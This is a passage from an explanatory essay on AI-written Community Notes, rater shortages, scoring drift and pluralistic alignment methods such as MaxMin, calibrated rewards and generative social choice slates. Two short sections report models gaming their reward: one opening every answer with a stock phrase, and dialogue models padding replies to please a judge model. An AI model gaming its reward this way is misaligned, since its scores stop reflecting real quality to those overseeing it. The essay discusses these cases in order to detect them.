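X could give more credit for success on hard subjects. In the American figures, election notes succeeded a little less than half as often as notes in general, so X could count each result on an election note about 2.1 times. A writer with a 5% hit rate on elections would then have an adjusted rate of 10.7% and a quota of about 70 notes a day instead of 15. Under the same rule, a writer who specialises in scams and has a 20% hit rate would get only 33 notes a day.

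Writers would respond by looking for the easiest posts within each hard subject, such as those that give the wrong closing time for polling stations. More credit also wouldn't make raters agree. At a hit rate of 5%, the 55 additional notes a day would add about three net helpful ones, and raters would have to read all 55.

Better sources may help more. In the United States, 21% of notes that cited professional fact-checks were rated helpful, well above the average. This could be because fact-checkers prefer claims they can settle clearly, but an AI writer could at least look for a fact-check first. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* reports interviews with 29 fact-checkers, who thought that community notes and AI writers could support their profession but not replace it. They have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but they are probably right about elections, because a fact-checker can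 publish a correction even if one side hates it.

### Bland and uniform notes

Training for approval can also make notes increasingly alike. Li and colleagues expect this from simple versions of RLCF, and they fear that an "optimally inoffensive" style would crowd out human writers with more character.

No study has measured whether this is happening on X, but *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes something similar elsewhere. A very small model learned to begin nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", usually followed by a phrase such as "I must inform you". Many of the answers were truthful, and the opening seems to have earned a high reward whatever came after it. Models from another family showed only mild habits, such as starting with "Certainly".

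A uniform format could make corrections easier to use, as it does for weather forecasts. But when notes are nearly identical, their ratings can't show whether another approach would work better. For example, supporters of a politician might respond better to a video of his own words than to a newspaper article. Any weakness in the standard style would also appear in every note.

Li and colleagues suggest rewarding novelty, grouping near-identical drafts and showing raters a small, varied selection. X's own writer already sometimes submits drafts from two different models on the same post, which gives raters a real alternative. X could also track how similar the public notes are from month to month, which would take very little work because all the texts are public.

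### Too many notes for the raters

A model can write another note for a few cents, but volunteers still have to rate it. If the number of notes doubles and the number of ratings stays the same, each note gets half as many ratings on average. The share of notes that become public can fall by far more than half, because a note effectively needs ten ratings to become public.

Suppose volunteers give 10,000 ratings a day, spread at random over 1,000 notes. The average note gets ten, and about 540 notes get at least ten. If writers submit 2,000 notes instead, the average falls to five and only about 64 notes get at least ten, which would leave the public with far fewer corrections.

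Real ratings aren't spread at random, since popular posts attract most of them. X has also avoided the worst of this so far. Optimising for approval helps here, because the Community Writer's filters and early deletions keep many drafts with no real chance of approval away from raters.

The shortage of raters already shows in Collaborative Notes, which had a median of five. De and colleagues found that these raters were unusually active, averaging 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for people who rated ordinary notes. When most volunteers don't have time to rate a note, a small group of enthusiasts decides the outcome. Notes also improved less after suggestions from the most partisan raters.

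The programme was losing volunteers even before AI writers arrived. Truong and colleagues report that the share of authors still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. They point out that people whose notes never appear are less likely to continue. If AI writers produce most of the notes that appear, more people could find that their own never do, and some of them may stop rating notes as well as writing them.

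Li and colleagues propose reusing notes that people have already approved. The 189 posts in NewsGuard's sample spread 27 claims, so one approved note could in principle correct an average of seven posts. But for 23 of those claims, none of the posts had a public note to reuse. Reuse reduces the ratings needed for rumours that raters agree about, but does little for the rest. The platform would also have to let people separately reject the match between a note and a new post, because an accurate note can be irrelevant to that post.

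### Drift in the scoring model

Community Notes keeps updating its estimates of raters' viewpoints as new ratings arrive. If models write most of the notes, and write them to score well with the algorithm, those estimates will increasingly be based on notes designed to avoid dividing raters.

This could change what the rater factor measures, because the factor captures whichever division among raters best explains the ratings. For two camps of equal size, a division's weight is roughly the share of notes it affects times the square of the gap between the camps' ratings.

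Suppose left and right differ by 0.6 on 30% of notes, which gives a weight of 0.108. People who like and dislike AI differ by 0.3 on the half of the notes that AI writes, which gives 0.045. Party is the main division, as X intends. Now suppose the models learn to write notes that both parties accept, so that left and right differ on only 10% of notes. The weight of party falls to 0.036, and attitudes to AI become the main division. With the same formula, a high note intercept would now mean that people who like AI and people who dislike it both liked the note. A note could then pass with much less agreement between left and right.

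This is a prediction, and X's real data may be far from that point. Li and colleagues raise the broader research questions of whether polished AI notes will change how people rate and whether the algorithm should adapt.

Truong and colleagues' simulations show that the algorithm's errors depend heavily on the mix of notes and raters. When notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful. When raters differed greatly in leniency, it suppressed more than 80% of the helpful notes. Notes written to please both sides should be less polarised, so the first kind of error might become rarer. However, writers cause drift by adapting to the algorithm, and the simulated writers didn't adapt.

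Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data provide a baseline from before AI writers. In the United States, a person's political leaning predicted which side of the scale the notes on their posts would fall on, with an AUC of 0.82 (0.5 is chance). The average across 13 countries was 0.81. If the same calculation on notes from 2026 gave a much lower figure, the scale would probably be tracking politics less closely.

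X could prevent some of the drift by estimating rater factors only from human-written notes, or by regularly asking people to rate a fixed set of older notes known to divide left and right. The second method would keep working if people stopped writing notes, but it would take ratings away from new notes.

Models that predict ratings drift in their own way, because they learn from old notes and then judge new ones that may look quite different. The best remedy is to collect fresh human ratings of the writing model's latest notes, including a sample of rejected drafts. But they only keep the prediction of approval up to date. If people on both sides believe a false note, collecting more ratings from them will make the predictor more confident that the note is good.

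### Limits on optimisation

A developer can also stop optimising before the score reaches its maximum. Common methods are to choose among fewer drafts, end training early, or increase the penalty for drifting from the original model. All of them give up some real improvement as well as false gains in the score, so the developer needs a way to tell when a higher score no longer reflects real improvement.

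One way to catch a model exploiting its judge is to check progress with a second judge that played no part in training. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to produce realistic conversation, using a small language model as the judge. The models learned to raise their scores by writing long, repetitive replies and by putting several possible answers in parentheses. When the researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, others appeared. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge that the researchers hadn't used for training. If scores rise with the training judge but not with the second one, that is a good reason to stop training.

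For Community Notes, a second judge that also predicts approval would miss errors that people on both sides accept. To catch them, the developer would need to save several versions of the model during training and have experts check the accuracy of notes from each. At 20 minutes a note, checking 400 notes from each of three versions would take 400 hours. The developer could then release the last version before the error rate rose, even if a later one had a higher bridging score.

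## Bridging compared with other ways to serve people who disagree

A developer can limit over-optimisation by stopping early, but may also question whether one text that both sides approve is the right target. Pluralistic alignment has several other aims, and models trained for different aims would answer the same question differently. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three aims that much of the later work starts from.

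### What each aim asks of a model

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the three with one question, whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their invented figures, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep the current access.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model sets out all the reasonable answers, so it would explain all three positions. (The Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide how much support is enough, and a low threshold gives fringe views the same standing as common ones. As a remedy, they suggest stating how much support each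 answer has. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several perspectives. An earlier system needed a group of models to do this.

A *steerable* model answers from the perspective the user specifies. If the user asks it to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, its answer has to follow from that priority. Steering towards a broad group is riskier, because the model may stereotype the group's views. The developer also has to decide which perspectives the model should refuse to adopt.

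A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as the population does. Over 1,000 conversations, it would recommend a broad expansion about 500 times, although each user would see only one answer. This is useful for simulating surveys, but a correct total can hide large errors about individual groups. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose option A. A model that swaps these percentages still gets the total of 50% right.

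Preference training seems to make models worse at matching the range of answers people give. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of models' and Americans' survey answers, where zero means the two are identical. After preference training, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for a Llama 2 model and from 0.36 to 0.52 for a Gemma model. These models are old and small, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

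Sorensen and colleagues place the bridging systems Community Notes and DeepMind's first consensus writer in a category separate from the three aims. In this category, a formula combines a jury's ratings into one number and so determines whose approval matters.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, choose a formula that protects the worst-off group. Their method sorts people into groups by their preferences, trains a reward model for each group, and then looks for the language model with the highest value of

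the lowest, over all groups u, of (average r_u) − β × drift

where r_u is group u's reward and drift is the distance from the starting model. They also prove that training on a single pooled reward must leave a group with distinctive preferences worse off than a model of its own would. The minimum loss is proportional to 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the raters, so it is 1.8 times as large for a group of 10% as for an equally distinctive group of 50%. In their example with film reviews, most people wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text. Ordinary training produced very positive text and ignored the wish for brevity. *MPO* (2025) objects that MaxMin is expensive, because it needs several reward models, and that balancing competing goals makes training unstable.

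*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) keeps several rewards without combining them. Under its condition, *pairwise calibration*, for any two answers, the share of rewards that score one higher should match the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer a broad expansion to one with exemptions, three of five equally weighted rewards should score the broad expansion higher. The error is the average squared difference between the two shares. A single reward has to score one answer higher, so its error on this pair is at least (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16.

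The method doesn't require knowing who gave which rating, and the number of rewards needed grows no faster than 1 divided by the permitted error. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can drop extreme rewards with a limited loss of accuracy. This is weak protection in a divided population, because a reward counts as extreme only if it disagrees with people at least twice as often as the best possible reward does. If the best one disagrees with people 30% of the time, another could disagree nearly 60% of the time and still be kept.

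The developer then trains one model for each reward. The system can show every model's answer, pick the model that suits the user, or choose one at random, so the same set of models can serve any of Sorensen and colleagues' three aims.

*Personalisation* means predicting what a particular user wants and providing it. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish it from pluralism because a model could please every user without representing their disagreements. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set of rewards to one for each person, partly because of the risk of echo chambers.

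### A slate in place of a consensus

The system in *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses many people's opinions to write a *slate*, a short list of statements that each represent an equal share of the group. People don't all have to accept the same text. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. A like-minded 40% of the group should get about two of the five, even if the other 60% strongly dislike them.

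The guarantee is called *balanced justified representation*. The system matches each of n people with one of k statements, and each statement with the same number of people. The guarantee requires that, for any statement someone could have written and any rating r, fewer than n/k people would rate that statement r or higher but rate their matched statement below r.

Suppose 25 of the 100 people would say that a statement calling for a total ban on abortion captures their view "excellently", and none of them rates their own statement as highly. Since 25 is more than 20, the slate fails. With only 15 such people, the slate could pass, even though it would represent them poorly.

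The matching stops a minority from getting more than its share of the slate. If two thirds of a group hold one view and a third hold another, some older definitions of representation would accept a slate with one statement for the majority and two for the minority, because everyone still gets a statement they like.

Fish and colleagues also require each person to have one statement that represents them well, because adding up a person's ratings of the whole slate favors vague statements. Suppose Ana rates one specific statement 3 and Ben rates it 0, Ben rates another 3 and Ana rates it 0, and both rate two vaguer statements 2. The two vague statements give each person a total of 4, compared with 3 for the two specific ones. Balanced justified representation favors the specific statements because each person gets one they rate 3.

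The system builds the slate one statement at a time. It first looks for a statement that a group of 20 people would all like, choosing the statement and group that make the lowest rating in the group as high as possible. It then sets those 20 people aside and repeats the process with the other 80. Fish and colleagues prove that the slate always meets the guarantee if the language model can perfectly predict people's ratings and find the best statement for a group.

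They also show that if the model could read only 16 of the 100 people's opinions at a time, no method could guarantee representation for every possible pattern of opinion. But the patterns that cause this are contrived. If opinions vary in a limited number of ways, the model can work from random samples whose size doesn't depend on the size of the population, so the method could work for a whole country.

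In practice, the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. It was bad at working out which people could agree with one another, so the team found like-minded groups with a clustering algorithm and had GPT-4o write a statement for each.

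In August 2024, 100 US residents described their views on abortion, and the system used them to write five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal abortion in cases of special hardship. Another 100 people then rated these statements and five that GPT-4o had written directly from the same opinions. For each set of five, the team matched 20 people with each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible.

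| How people rated their own statement | Slate from the full method | Slate from GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" (6) | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" (5) | 30 people | 28 people |
| Less than "well" (below 3) | 1 person | 3 people |
| Average | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 people | 9 people |

A group has a shared complaint if all its members rated the same statement on the other slate higher than any of them rated their own. A slate fails the guarantee only if at least 20 people share a complaint. Both slates passed, but each was tested only against the five statements on the other.

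The 84% who felt at least "excellently" represented can't be compared with approval of a consensus statement, because the team chose each person's match from five statements after seeing the ratings. The average rating over all people and all ten statements was only 2.74. People found one statement that suited them and thought much less of the others, which is when a single text does badly. However, GPT-4o alone did almost as well as the full method, so most of the benefit probably came from writing five statements instead of one.

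This method can also serve the other aims, depending on the size of the slate. If the slate has one statement, the process searches for the text with the highest minimum rating. This is a strict form of bridging that treats each person as a separate side. If the slate has as many statements as there are people, each person gets their own.

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) extends the guarantee to statements of different lengths, so that each opinion gets space in proportion to its support. Otherwise, a slate could mislead readers by giving two opposing opinions equal space when one has far more supporters. An Overton-pluralistic answer can mislead them in the same way.

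### Three requests

The table shows how each aim would handle three requests. The first is about a false rumour, believed by 30% of the public, that a candidate received none of the newly counted votes. The second is about whether abortion is wrong. The third comes from a town that is divided over car-free streets and wants one public statement.

| Aim | The vote count | Abortion | The town |
|---|---|---|---|
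| Bridging | The correction, if both sides accept it | One answer that both sides find fair | The statement with the best support across the divide |
| Overton | The official count | The main moral positions | A list of the three positions |
| Steerable | The official count, unless the developer allows steering on facts | The view the user asks for | The view of whoever gives the instructions |
| Distributional | The rumour, in about 30% of answers | One view, drawn at random | A broad expansion, half the time |
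| MaxMin | Possibly a mixture of truth and rumour | A balanced answer, or a mixture of partisan ones | The statement that suits the worst-off group best |
| Calibrated rewards | Truth or rumour, depending on the reward | Several views, or one of them | A text that merges several views |
| Personalisation | Whatever the user prefers to hear | The user's own view | A different statement for each resident |
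| Slate | The rumour among the statements, if enough people believe it | Several views, in proportion | Several statements |

The vote count has a correct answer, and approval is a poor way to find it. Suppose believers of the rumour rate the correction 0.2 and the rumour 0.9, while everyone else rates them 0.9 and 0.1. A vague reply about "unanswered questions" gets 0.4 from believers and 0.5 from the rest. A bridging score based on the lower rating favours the vague reply, while one based on the midpoint favours the correction. MaxMin averages each group's reward over everything the model writes. Without the drift penalty, its optimum is for the model to give the correction in 53% of its answers and the rumour in the other 47%, which gives both groups an average reward of about 0.53.

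Overton pluralism handles the rumour best, but only because Sorensen and colleagues reserve it for questions without an established correct answer. They count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or an overwhelming majority accepts it. A rumour that 30% of people believe also seems to meet their definition of a reasonable answer, so verification has to take priority over popularity. Someone must still judge whether the official count is conclusive, and the believers dispute that it is.

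On abortion, an Overton answer helps someone who wants to think the question through, and a steerable one helps someone who wants to understand the Catholic position, but a random draw helps neither. Bridging may produce something close to an Overton answer, as it often did in Stray and colleagues' PARETO study. But an answer gets a higher bridging score if it leaves out whatever the other side finds offensive. Many opponents of abortion believe that it kills a person with a right to life. An answer that softened this claim might win more approval from supporters of abortion rights, but it would misrepresent the opponents' view.

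Several of the aims don't suit the town. Residents would be baffled if the council chose its position at random, and a separate statement for each household wouldn't be a public statement. A list of the three positions would be accurate, but it wouldn't show what the town can agree on.

### When everyone has to share one text

The case for bridging is strongest when everyone must live with the same text. A council adopts one policy, and a correction under a post has to serve all its readers. Tessler and colleagues give the example of the United States, where patients, doctors and experts took 20 years to work out a new rule for allocating donated kidneys. In such cases, the realistic alternatives to bridging are often a majority vote or a decision by whoever is in charge, and both can ignore the smaller side.

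Even then, cross-group approval isn't the only thing that matters. A rule for allocating donor kidneys could be fair even if the patients who lose out under it reject it.

Sometimes there is also no need to publish only one text. A council could publish a slate of statements that shows residents where their neighbours stand, together with a single statement about what to do next, which the council could act on.

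A private answer rarely needs to be acceptable to people who disagree with the user. If a resident wants help with a speech against car-free streets, supporters of the scheme don't have to like it. Bridging is more useful for choices that apply to many users, such as the written principles a model follows with everyone or its default answer to people who haven't stated a view. But private answers can still affect other people. For example, a chatbot that tells each voter what they want to believe about a vote count harms the whole electorate.

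### Comparisons on the same data

No study appears to have compared all these aims with the same people and questions. PARETO comes closest, because its participants rated both one-sided and balanced answers. Compared with an answer that has a paragraph for each side, a one-sided answer scores about 0.06 higher in approval (on a scale from 0 to 1) when it favours the user's side, but about 0.21 lower when it favours the other side. Favouring one side therefore raises average approval only if the model guesses the user's side correctly at least 78% of the time. For a user who hasn't stated a view, the balanced answer is usually the safer choice. These figures measure only approval, though, and people may learn more from an answer they like less.

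Other experiments compare training toward a particular aim with ordinary training. Chakraborty and colleagues report that MaxMin outperformed existing methods on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, both small models by current standards. Halpern and colleagues found that their sets of rewards matched the split in people's preferences better than the best possible single reward. A single reward can't represent a split, so it was bound to do badly on this measure. The result shows that the training method works, but it doesn't show that users are better off.

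Few studies test Overton pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 works that pursue one of the three aims and check the results against a defined human population. Only four test whether a model covers the range of views, and none does so separately for different countries or social groups.

Researchers could compare bridging with a slate without collecting new data, because Fish and colleagues have published the responses from their abortion study, in which the second group of 100 people rated all ten statements. Researchers could pick the single statement with the best support among both Biden and Trump voters, then count how many of the 100 people felt well represented by it.

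### Objections to consensus as an aim

Revel and Pénigaud criticise what they call the "bridging hypothesis", the assumption that a statement represents a group if otherwise dissimilar people endorse it. They imagine 100 Democrats who all agree with one another and 100 Republicans who all agree with one another, except for one Democrat and one Republican who share a different opinion on a couple of issues. That opinion would count as bridging, and therefore as representative, although the other 198 people don't hold it.

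How serious this is depends on how statements are scored, so a designer can avoid the absurd result. If the score is the lower of the two parties' approval rates, the shared opinion gets 1% and beats a party-line statement, which has 100% support in one party and none in the other. If the score is the midpoint of the two rates, the party-line statement wins by 50% to 1%. The Polis formula also ranks the party-line statement higher, by 0.0097 to 0.0004, because of the numbers it adds to protect small groups. Community Notes would publish neither statement, since it requires a minimum score.

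But the criticism of the word "representative" applies to every version. A statement that 80% of both parties accept describes what they share and leaves out what divides them, so a slate gives a much better picture of public opinion.

Revel and Pénigaud also suspect that the Community Notes algorithm can place raters in opposing camps even when their ratings contain no such division. They did not test this, but if they are right, notes would sometimes need approval from both sides of a divide that the algorithm created.

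A related objection is that bridging favours what people already agree on. In 1850, a proposal to give women the vote would have failed any test of broad approval. A slate of five statements might also have left it out, because too few people supported it to earn one of the five places, and an Overton-pluralistic model might have excluded it as unreasonable. Every approach that depends on existing support neglects new ideas, but bridging does so more than most because it also requires a new idea to have support among its opponents.

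One reply is that people's views can change during a discussion, as they did in the Habermas Machine experiments. Tessler and colleagues add that designers can choose a rule that gives minority views more weight. This helps minorities whose views the designer considers worth amplifying, but it doesn't settle who should make that choice.

Consensus can also hide conflicts that are a necessary part of politics. Tenants and landlords fighting over rent control may both approve a statement that "everyone deserves a thriving community". The statement makes the dispute look settled while rents don't change, which suits the landlords. Zaghouani cites Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who argue that relying on technology to solve political problems takes the politics out of them. A statement that named the dispute would be more honest, but tenants might still do better by organising against the landlords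 than by looking for wording the landlords can accept.

The Habermas Machine's name has also drawn an objection. According to Zaghouani, the scholar Volpe argues that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for the kind of discussion that should guide deliberation, rather than as the goal of deliberation.

Habermas connected agreement with legitimacy. As Zaghouani summarises him, a norm is valid if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion. This tests the reasons for a norm, and high ratings for a text can't show that it would pass, because people can click "agree" without hearing each other's reasons. Revel and Pénigaud make a similar point about the Habermas Machine. For Habermas, people change their attitudes by giving reasons to one another, and adding up their statements doesn't replace that exchange.

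This is a strong objection to calling the machine's output the result of deliberation in Habermas's sense, but a weaker one to using the machine, since a group can find a draft useful without believing it meets his standard. Tessler and colleagues describe the system as one part of a deliberation and leave other parts, such as managing the live discussion, to people or other software.

How the authorities present the text afterwards matters more. Revel and Pénigaud worry less about a gap between the public and its representatives than about claims that the gap has been closed, because anyone who objects then seems to oppose the people. If the council publishes its statement on car-free streets as "what our town thinks", a resident who disagrees is treated as an outsider. She can still argue that her neighbours are wrong if the council instead publishes the same words as a proposal, along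 with the level of support in each camp and the main objections.
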